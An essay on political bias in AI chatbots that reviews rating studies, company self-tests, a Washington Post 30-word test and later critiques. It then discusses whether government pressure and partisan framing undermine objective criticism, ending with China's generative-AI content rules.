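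The scores look small. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives averages of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3 and −0.02 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with negative numbers meaning a slant towards the Democrats. An average of −0.17 could mean that everyone saw a faint slant, or that most people saw none and a minority saw a strong one. The topic counts are easier to interpret. Participants thought o3 leaned towards the Democrats on 27 topics and neither way on three, while Gemini leaned towards the Democrats on six, towards the Republicans on three and neither way on 21. Fox Business opened its report by saying that all major models have a left-wing bias, which puts Gemini in the same group as o3.

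Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven, although Republicans thought it was stronger. Their agreement is hard to dismiss as a conservative grievance, since Democrats had no obvious reason to find fault with answers that favoured their own side. The ratings are also the nearest thing to a shared standard in these disputes, because people with opposed politics answered the same question about the same texts.

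Hall described a second round from late summer 2025 in an essay, Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*. Republicans again saw more of a left-leaning slant than others did, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models he compared. Grok had become the most left-leaning. Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted higher in quality, although partisans rated answers that favoured their own party more highly than others did. A company therefore has a commercial reason to aim for neutrality, even without a government rule.

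The researchers also found that when they simply told the models to be neutral, participants saw less slant and reported more trust in the answers. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex" and "careful", so some of the improvement may come from their tone, since a hedged answer can leave out the same arguments as a blunt one. But Harrison describes a neutral answer from a Google model that gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty, whereas an Alibaba model had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

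Ratings measure how answers look to readers, who can be wrong. Hall acknowledges that a correct answer may look biased. The problem is limited in this study because the answers to most of the questions depended on values, but it would be serious in a study of vaccines.

OpenAI told Fox Business that its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, instructs ChatGPT to take an objective view of politics, and that users can adjust the chatbot to their preferences. The researchers replied that they had measured how users saw the default answers, whatever the company intended. Grimmer thought it was far too early to regulate based on such findings and hoped companies would use them to improve their products.

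### The companies test themselves

OpenAI published its own test on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, one version attacks "racist border militarization" and another claims that the country is being invaded. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 0 is best, for five faults:

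- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other without being asked to
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. OpenAI's graders and the American public thus both judged o3 to be biased. The scores are hard to interpret, though, because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero. OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on charged ones. It also found that strongly worded liberal questions made its models less objective than conservative ones did, which supports part of the conservative complaint.

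OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias, but the rate among political responses could be much higher, because most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of political responses could be biased, and if one in a thousand were, up to 10 percent could be. OpenAI says that the low rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are, but doesn't say what proportion of questions they make up.

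MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center, rejected OpenAI's finding that bias appears mainly with charged questions. Its researchers had received answers they considered biased to calmly worded questions, including one that asked for a one-word answer on which party was more responsible for that autumn's government shutdown. A one-word limit leaves no room to explain how both parties contributed, and OpenAI had designed its test to avoid such forced choices. However, real users may also ask for one-word answers, and a chatbot could answer "both" or "disputed".

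Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published on 13 November 2025, used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories, jokes and analysis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. If a model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, it lost marks for even-handedness.

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
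| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic reported that two rivals had scored slightly above its own models and treated the top four as roughly equal. The comparison was not quite fair, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic had also recently added instructions on even-handedness to Claude's prompt. It says that system prompts can noticeably affect the results, so GPT-5 might have done better with the one used in ChatGPT.

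The models scored much lower on a second measure, how often an answer acknowledged the opposing view. Claude Opus 4.1 led with 46 percent. A low figure isn't always a fault, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side's case in it. On the third measure, refusals, Llama had the highest rate at 9 percent and Grok refused almost nothing. Anthropic lists other limits, including the test's focus on American politics and on single answers, and says there is no agreed definition of political bias.

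In his essay, Hall objects to companies grading themselves. He argues that a model with a slant may not detect it, and his research found that models' judgments of bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans. He adds that the public won't trust the results regardless. Anthropic had anticipated part of this objection by trying other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent of the time. But two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right.

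The graders did disagree about Llama. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Outsiders can investigate such cases because Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions. OpenAI published sample questions and a simplified version of its instructions, which are enough to understand its method but not to repeat it.

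### Uptake or compliance

Both companies published their tests within four months of Trump's order on "woke AI", and Anthropic published about a month after David Sacks attacked it. The timing suggests that they were trying to satisfy the government, but their earlier work suggests that they were also answering criticism. Anthropic had trained Claude on traits related to even-handedness since early 2024 and had reported bias tests since February 2025, five months before the order. OpenAI had told Fox Business in May that its Model Spec required objectivity.

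The content of the tests also suggests that OpenAI was responding to criticism more than completing a formality. The company dropped the quiz format that researchers had criticised and admitted an asymmetry that its opponents could use against it. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* says that the company held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Critics could raise objections there, but the sessions were private, and the public cannot trace a particular change in ChatGPT to a particular objection.

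Neither company mentions the executive order in its post. But both had suitable documents ready when OMB's December memo let agencies ask vendors for bias tests, and Anthropic had already used prompt pairs, the method the memo mentions. A company can use the same test to answer its critics and please a customer. Neither company's newest model did badly, so it is unclear whether either company would have published such a result.

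### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

On 24 June 2026 The Washington Post published a test of the models behind six chatbots, using political questions designed by researchers. The Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, told each model to answer in no more than 30 words and left personalisation off. A reporter read the answers and recorded whether each included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. The Post also checked that the models answered consistently. The figures below come from Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, except those in the last two columns, which are calculated from the others.

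| Model | Only left | Only right | Both | One-sided in total | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | 83% | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | 77% | 63 points |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | 53% | 47 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | 43% | 43 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 73% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | 7% | 7 points |

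Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, but Arya still gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers. This is good evidence that a chatbot's slant does not have to reflect its maker's wishes, and it fits the explanation that much of the slant comes from training text.

Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced", but only Gemini nearly always gave both sides. Grok gave only one side in almost three-quarters of its answers, more often than Claude did, and looked balanced overall because its left-leaning and right-leaning answers were nearly equal in number. The percentages correspond to 30 questions per model, so Grok gave 12 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones.

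Google told the Post that Gemini is designed to favour no ideology, and Anthropic said that it trains Claude to treat different viewpoints equally and tests for bias before every launch. Mediaite reported that OpenAI had not responded, but Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* reports the company's position that ChatGPT is objective by default. These statements and the Post's results could both be accurate if the format caused the one-sided answers.

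### The test repeated without the word limit

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to check this. It reports similar results for GPT-5.5 and Claude with the Post's instructions, and then results with the constraints removed one at a time. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
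|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No writing instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No writing instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The word limit has an obvious effect, since 30 words leave little room for more than one argument. Another instruction, not to give "the essay" a title, seemed to matter more than the demand for simple language. The author suspects that the word "essay" led the models to argue for one side, but the evidence is tentative because the differences fell within the margin of error.

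Dropping the fringe questions is more debatable. The Post had counted support for using the US military to conquer new territory as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would reject that position. The author kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The rule is sensible, but the author chose it after seeing the Post's findings, and a different threshold would give a different result.

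Some slant remained in the repeat. Longer answers can include a token mention of the other side, so the author also had two newer models check which side each answer favoured. At least some preference for the left appeared in 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers and 30 percent of Claude's. Most preferences were mild, and only about a tenth of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly left-wing. The grading models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Hall's objection applies here too, though the author checked a sample by hand and found few errors.

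One reader objected that counting arguments is a poor test, since a model could always present both sides and still choose the left-wing policy every time. The stricter scores suggest that GPT-5.5 often does something like this when it has room to explain its answers.

### What became of the headline figure

The Post's result spread mainly as the 80 percent figure, without mention of the word limit that helped produce it. Mediaite put "huge liberal bias" in its headline and quoted the Post's description of the method further down. The headline did not mention that Gemini gave both sides in 28 of 30 answers. Digital Trends said that chatbots could be "quietly affecting your voting decisions", then said that the test hadn't measured any effect on voting.

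The conservative Media Research Center had already complained, Fox News reported, that chatbots rely on left-wing news outlets, which could explain such a result. But the Post coded the chatbots' arguments, not their sources, and a chatbot could cite conservative newspapers while still arguing for abolishing the death penalty.

The LessWrong post also has a political purpose. Its author warns that the Post's report supports a false story told by Trump and could help him force companies to skew their chatbots in his favour. That fear doesn't affect the figures, which anyone can check because the author published the code and data. The Post also published its code. The author's scoring matched the newspaper's on 178 of 180 answers, so the two sides agreed almost completely about what the answers contained. They disagreed about whether the instructions were fair.

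### Grok in different tests

Tests of Grok's political slant have produced such different results that politicians can choose one that supports their view. American raters judged it the most left-leaning major model in late summer 2025. That autumn, the quizzes used by Brookings showed it moving to the right, and Anthropic's paired prompts put it among the most even-handed models. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favoured the left.

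Some of these differences are probably real changes, since xAI rewrote Grok's instructions several times. Results also depend on the test method. In the October 2026 test of midterm picks, in which Grok favoured Republicans, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, Bot Mutiny reports. OpenAI's own test had found its earlier models close to objective on neutral questions, but it measured explanations rather than picks and left out web search, so neither finding is much evidence for or against the other.

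Factual errors can also mislead voters, and a wrong polling date would do more harm than a slight slant. Forum AI's study found factual errors in about 36 percent of the four chatbots' answers on elections, and Grok's error rate was nearly 52 percent.

### Whether a chatbot can be neutral

Critics argue that neutrality is impossible because someone has to choose which questions deserve two sides. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and it replied that each person must decide. Hall cites this reply, which Google quickly fixed, as a failure of excessive neutrality. Nearly everyone would agree with the correction, but it required Google to make a moral judgment.

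The Post's test provides an even better example for the charge that giving both sides is itself a political choice. According to The Decoder, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for military conquest, which was that new territory could strengthen the American economy. The Post's rules counted this answer as balanced and simple opposition to wars of conquest as left-leaning, although many conservatives would also have opposed them. The Decoder objects more generally that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model could improve its score by casting doubt on facts.

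Whether a model seems balanced also depends on where a country's political centre is. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote about 148,000 analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts on 107 issues from that year's Swedish election. The researchers compared the positions in these texts with those of Sweden's parties. Most of the models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok stood well apart, on migration, crime and gender. Public health insurance is a left-wing cause in the United States but settled policy in Sweden, so the same answer may look partisan in one country and moderate in the other. Hall adds that neutrality tends to favour the status quo, because a chatbot that won't criticise existing arrangements helps to keep them in place.

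Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, its defenders can argue that chatbots can come closer to it. An answer on the death penalty that leaves out deterrence and victims' families is less neutral than one that includes them. Americans of both parties could see such differences, and a short instruction reduced the slant they saw. People can also check whether Anthropic meets its goal of describing each side's views in terms that side would accept, by asking members of that side. Gemini answered the same questions as GPT-5.5 under the same word limit and gave both sides far more often, so the impossibility of perfect neutrality is a poor excuse for GPT-5.5's one-sided answers.

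Approximation works best where people agree on the facts and disagree about values. On other questions, Hall wants models to say plainly when the evidence is overwhelming, but someone still has to decide when it is. To address this, he proposes that companies explain when their models stay neutral and when they assert a conclusion, and that outsiders check whether the models behave as described. Ceren Budak, who studies politics on digital platforms at the University of Michigan, made a similar request after the Post's test. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that she would like companies to state their current values so that people know what they are using. A conservative and a progressive could both hold a company to such a statement, even if they would draw the line between fact and opinion in different places.

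## Whether partisan framing and state power rule out objective criticism

A company can publish a full statement of its chatbot's values and still abandon them when an official threatens it. A pessimist could conclude that nobody can judge those values on their merits while governments have so much power over the companies. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Criticism of a chatbot's values is objective only if nobody settles the dispute by political or economic power. This is Longino's norm of tempered equality.
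2. State leverage lets a government settle such disputes by power.
3. Therefore, criticism of a chatbot's values is not objective while a government has leverage over its maker.

State power doesn't by itself rule out objective criticism, because a government may hold power without using it. GSA could have imposed its first neutrality clause on vendors, but it dropped most of the wording after they objected. Hicks quotes a 1990 sentence in which Longino objected to communities where some assumptions dominate because the people who hold them have political power. Her objection applies only where power has made those assumptions dominant, and a government with leverage doesn't always achieve that.

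Tempered equality is more useful as a norm if leverage spoils criticism only when a government uses it because of a company's position, or when the company changes its chatbot's answers because it expects the government to do so. Jawboning works through that expectation. The pessimist could read the norm more strictly, so that a government breaches it simply by being able to win through power. But any government can tax, investigate or ban the companies on its territory, so on this reading no product has ever received objective criticism, and we can't use the norm to distinguish fair disputes from unfair ones. The less strict reading requires evidence about each dispute, which is hard to find because companies rarely leave a record of acting out of fear.

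Partisan framing could do similar damage even without threats. If people decide whether a chatbot is biased based on which party says so, arguments won't change their minds.

### How strongly party labels affect judgment

Researchers study this with party cues, which signal where a party stands on an issue. In *Party Over Policy*, a set of four studies from 2003, Cohen gave students news articles about a welfare policy, varying whether the policy was generous or stringent and which party supported it. According to the *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011), reversing the parties moved the students' attitudes by 25 to 43 percent of the scale, while changing the policy moved them by 15 to 21 percent. (One step on a five-point scale is 25 percent.) Cohen also found that the party's position affected what students assumed the policy would do and how moral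 it seemed. The students denied that their party had influenced them, but thought that other people, especially their opponents, were open to such influence.

If people react to chatbots in the same way, someone who hears that the other party has complained about an answer may read the answer differently and sincerely deny that the complaint influenced them. But each of Cohen's studies had only 28 to 79 students, all with strong partisan views, and the articles described the policy in a paragraph or two.

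Bullock ran two larger experiments, with 2,473 and 3,713 American adults. In the first, participants read about a governor's plan to expand or cut Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some versions of the article reported that most Democrats had voted for the plan and most Republicans against it, some reversed the parties' positions, and some didn't mention the parties. Every version described the policy at length. Across the two experiments, changing the policy moved attitudes by 21 to 28 percent, while reversing the parties' positions moved them by 9 to 11 percent. Bullock warns that people rarely know even a little about a policy, so his results may apply to a better-informed public than the real one.

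Earlier experiments listed in the appendix suggest that it also matters whether people judge one candidate or compare two. When students read about a single candidate, switching his party moved their approval by 3 percent and changing his voting record moved it by 23 percent. When they compared two rival candidates, party moved it by 10 percent and voting record by only 1 to 2 percent. The result for rivals is worrying because partisan framing turns a complaint about one product into a contest between camps, although the students were judging politicians, not chatbots.

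Later researchers asked whether a party cue stops people from listening to arguments. In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. The messages stayed about as persuasive when participants learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite side. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?* that participants treated the leader's position and the argument as two separate pieces of evidence. Brailey and Kelly reanalysed the study in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* (2024) and got the same results. In the experiment, though, the leaders took positions without giving reasons, whereas real politicians and friendly media give many.

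*Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking alone did not. A critic who publishes the question and the chatbot's full answer therefore probably helps readers more than one who urges them to be fair.

Partisans also respond somewhat to the other side. Hertz (2021) replicated an experiment in which partisans adjusted their views in response to leaders of both parties, and *Updating amidst Disagreement* reports that people who know their own party's view still consider the opposing one. Both liberals and conservatives responded to party cues, mostly in the same way, in the four experiments of *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues*.

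These experiments were about policies and politicians, not chatbots. In the 2025 rating study, Americans of both parties agreed to some extent about slant without being told which company's model had written an answer.

### Faults that opponents notice

Partisan critics also look for faults that friendly ones miss, as conservatives did with Gemini and Public Citizen's coalition did with Grok. Levisohn (2001), in *Inclusion and Objectivity*, objects that spotting a bias doesn't show which side's view is distorted. A conservative might notice that a chatbot treats gun control mainly as a question of public safety and hardly mentions rights. The critic would have learned something about the chatbot's assumptions, but would still need to argue that rights deserve more space.

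Partisan attacks can also make their targets less willing to listen. Hicks (2023) draws on a history of behaviour genetics, the study of how genes affect behaviour. After critics such as the biologist Richard Lewontin attacked the field as a whole, its members adopted what Hicks calls "a kind of fortress mentality". They kept answering technical criticisms to some extent, but accepted no responsibility for how racists used their research.

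Google's response to the Gemini scandal was similar in that its published explanation covered technical faults but not its staff's outlook. A company that treats every complaint as part of a campaign against "woke AI" may address only the problems that engineers can fix.

### Which critics deserve a hearing

A company doesn't have to keep answering every critic indefinitely. Longino says that a community may not exclude a point of view arbitrarily, so it may exclude one for a good reason. Philosophers have looked for such reasons mainly in cases where an industry funded efforts to create doubt. Biddle and Leuschner count dissent as harmful if wrongly rejecting the established view would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks accepted standards, and the dissent protects producers at the expense of a public that bears most of the risk. The tobacco industry's long denial that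 smoking causes cancer meets these conditions.

In *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?*, Miller reports an objection from Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann that a test based on whether dissent protects an industry would miss people who deny that HIV causes AIDS. These people also harm the public, but they act against the interests of the companies that sell AIDS drugs. The test would miss many exaggerated complaints about chatbots too, because the critics often stand to gain votes or attention and have no product to protect.

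Miller would reject dissent on broader grounds: if an illegitimate political process produced it, if it imposes unfair risks on some groups, or if its standard of evidence is too loose or too rigged to support a meaningful claim. To illustrate rigging, he describes an industry researcher who fed genetically modified corn to ladybugs and found that almost all had died after eight days. In the next experiment, the researcher stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe. A critic who asks a chatbot the same question fifty times and publishes only the worst answer rigs the evidence in much the same way, but other people can expose this by repeating the question.

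Claims about motives are harder to check, as when Sacks and Hegseth both implied that Anthropic didn't mean what it said. Miller doubts that anyone can reliably identify bad faith, since scientists do research for many reasons at once. The philosopher Heather Douglas suggests ignoring "inquirer façades", people who only pretend to follow the norms of inquiry, but Hicks finds it unclear whether her definition depends on their intentions or their behaviour. Behaviour is easier to judge because outsiders can see whether a critic corrected a claim after a good reply, and sometimes whether a company acted on the complaints it invited.

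A rule against insincerity could also exclude too many people. In *Is Longino's Conception of Objectivity Feminist?* (2011), Hicks considered the proposal to exclude sexists from science because they can't sincerely treat women as equals. The same reasoning would exclude some feminists, who think that disadvantaged groups understand certain things better than others do. It could also exclude most committed partisans, since few of them think their opponents understand the world as well as they do.

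Nash argues in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science* that acting against harmful dissent is sometimes the best option because leaving it alone is also dangerous. That may be true, but the officials who might act in the chatbot disputes are often parties to them. Hicks suggests a milder measure for racist and sexist research than banning it, which is to demand stronger evidence before supporting it. Reporters and companies could do something similar without help from the state. They could ask a critic who has misled them before for full transcripts and repeated trials, and still read what the critic sends.

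### Companies that already have more power

Defenders of state leverage can object that there was no equality for a government to destroy, since Musk could have Grok's instructions rewritten overnight, which no user could do. Whether this justifies intervention depends on what equality means, and Hicks describes two readings of Longino's norm. Formal equality gives everyone the same standing and nobody special privileges. The novelist Anatole France mocked this ideal by praising a law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. Relational equality aims to replace social hierarchies with relations between equals. Hicks thinks Longino's text is ambiguous between the two.

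A government that threatens a company over its opinions breaches formal equality. Someone who prefers relational equality could reply that the company was already dominating its users and that the government has put the company and its users on a more equal footing. Hicks also rejects the idea that only states can censor, citing John Stuart Mill's warning that society can tyrannise its members. By the same reasoning, a company that decides what hundreds of millions of people read could tyrannise them.

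This defence works only if users end up with more influence. When the Pentagon demands that a company accept its terms, the public has as little say as before, whichever side wins. A law that gave independent researchers access to models would give leverage to people who now have none.

Wray (1999) argues in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology* that Longino never wanted to remove every social influence from inquiry, because people can't reason without some social influences. She wanted to distinguish arrangements that make criticism effective from those that merely serve somebody's preferences. A disclosure law makes criticism more effective, while a ban on "dogmas such as DEI" enforces the preferences of the officials who chose that example. The ban's defenders would say it removes engineers' preferences.

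Wray also cites research suggesting that decentralised university systems respond better to criticism than centralised ones, and he infers that political power is less likely to protect anyone's assumptions in decentralised systems. If the same is true of chatbots, competition between companies would promote equality more than one official definition of neutrality would. Its effect would still be limited, because most of the leading chatbots lean the same way and a user who switches may meet the same assumptions.

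### What an election entitles a government to do

Officials can also claim to speak for people whom developers overlook. A conservative who thinks nobody at an AI company shares his outlook can vote in national elections even though he has no vote in the company.

Some of Longino's critics would give democratic bodies a larger role. Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, reports Anna Leuschner's argument that Longino's account risks circularity unless it accepts some "political intrusion" into science, meaning a democratically accountable process that helps shape the community of inquirers. Sample himself argues that Longino's norms rest on political liberalism, and that philosophers who recommend such norms should be open about the politics involved. Someone who rejects liberalism may see no reason to accept tempered equality just because Longino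 calls it a condition of knowledge.

The liberal tradition also limits what an election can justify. Sample notes that Mill feared control by the majority as well as by the government. Winning an election entitles a president to direct what agencies buy and to propose laws, but it doesn't make his opinion of critical race theory more likely to be right. The citizens who voted against him are also entitled to be heard.

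Any power that one government uses to put pressure on AI companies passes to the next. OMB's memo prohibits "ideological dogmas" without naming one, so a later president could apply the phrase to scepticism about climate change or to religious teaching on marriage. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic partly over restrictions built into Claude, and a Democratic defence secretary might try the same argument against xAI. Conservatives who trust Trump's officials to define neutrality therefore have to trust their successors too. Fear of the other party could lead both parties to support limits on these powers, although officials who expect to lose office may prefer to use the powers while they can.

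Overlooked people can also take part without a government speaking for them. Researchers can recruit people from both parties to rate a chatbot's answers, as they did in 2025. A company may act on such ratings because it accepts the criticism or because it wants more customers, but the raters can't ban its products.

### When a powerful critic is right

Whether a complaint is true does not depend on who makes it. Levisohn makes a similar point against Longino, arguing that people think a theory is correct because of how the world is, rather than because an inclusive community accepted it. His example is Thabo Mbeki, the South African president who publicly doubted that HIV causes AIDS. By mid-2000 Mbeki had apparently accepted the scientific view, and Levisohn thinks international agencies pressured him into it. Levisohn is still inclined to defend the pressure, because the scientists were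 right and their knowledge could save lives.

Wray had already answered a related objection from Philip Kitcher. On Wray's reading, Longino doesn't define truth as whatever a community agrees on. She can therefore accept that someone who gives in to bullying may end up with a true belief, and that a senator's complaint may be correct even if the senator should not have made a threat.

The reason for a correction still affects how much good it does. A company persuaded by a critic understands what was wrong and can fix similar cases nobody has complained about, while a company that is threatened learns only which answers annoy the official. If critics convinced Google that historical pictures should be accurate, it had reason to check its pictures of Indian or Mexican history too, but if they only frightened it, it could stop once the Founding Fathers looked right. Pressure on Mbeki also had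 limited effect, since his government resisted a national antiretroviral treatment programme until 2003.

A threat also deprives users of information. Suppose a chatbot begins to describe a president's record more favourably a week after his officials threatened its maker. The new description may be more accurate. Without the threat, users could have taken the change as a sign that somebody had found an error, but now they have to consider that the company may have given in.

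A company can be persuaded by a criticism and also afraid of the official who makes it. Google had good reasons to withdraw Gemma from its developers' website after Senator Blackburn complained, and it also had an interest in placating her. Readers can assess such cases by asking whether the company's explanation would persuade someone with nothing to fear, and whether the company keeps the change after the official has left office.

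Levisohn's objection is most convincing where records can settle the question. Where they can't, as with how to rank presidents on antisemitism or whether a chatbot should volunteer an opinion about abortion, people have little basis for judging a company's policy except how well it has withstood criticism. A threat that prevents or distorts that criticism therefore does more harm in these cases.

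### Norms that no community fully meets

Scientists don't fully meet Longino's norms either. Famous professors get more attention than unknown ones, and whoever pays for research influences which questions scientists study. Kitcher, quoted by Sample, called Longino's description of a democratic community "quite short and very sketchy", and it gives little help in deciding how much inequality is too much. So falling short of the norms may not be a serious criticism of the chatbot disputes.

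Levisohn describes the norms as a kind of "objectivity-index", on which a community can score higher or lower. If he is right, the pessimist's argument does not hold in general, because critics in a very unequal dispute may still have somewhere to speak and get some answers on the merits. A government also can't excuse its failures by pointing out that nobody meets the norms perfectly. In the spring of 2026, the same administration invited comments on GSA's clause and enforced its ban on Anthropic, and vendors could influence the clause far more easily than Anthropic could influence the ban.

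An index still needs a way to combine the scores. An official's threat might get a neglected complaint answered in two days, which would improve uptake but damage equality, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two.

### China's content rules

Among the countries with leading AI companies, China comes closest to full state authority over a chatbot's values. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures for generative AI services offered to the public. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit generating content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They also contain more ordinary rules against discrimination, pornography and false information. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment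 and register its algorithm with the authorities.

In April 2023, Chinese authorities released draft rules for public comment that required generated content to be true and accurate. In the final version, they instead ask providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The US General Services Administration (GSA) later similarly settled for "reasonable efforts".

China's standard is also more precise than Trump's order. Under technical requirements published in February 2024, providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions the provider has marked for refusal and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, so a company can't comply simply by making its model avoid politics.

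Chinese developers therefore have a public standard, and in 2023 they could comment on the rules. But Longino also requires that people be able to criticise the standard itself. Developers can argue with officials about how to measure refusals, but neither they nor their users can safely argue that a chatbot should present the case against Communist Party rule.

The Chinese government defends its control of online content as a matter of sovereignty and social stability, and democracies restrict some content too. Germany bans Nazi propaganda, but Germans may campaign against the ban and challenge it in independent courts. American AI companies also have more freedom than Chinese ones. Trump's order covers what agencies buy. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, kept selling Claude to the public and won most of its case before one federal judge. If American courts stopped hearing such cases,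 the government could come closer to China's degree of control without writing any content rules.

Even China's rules don't prevent all criticism. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, users abroad showed that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek had let anyone download the model, and the American company Perplexity soon retrained a copy to answer such questions.
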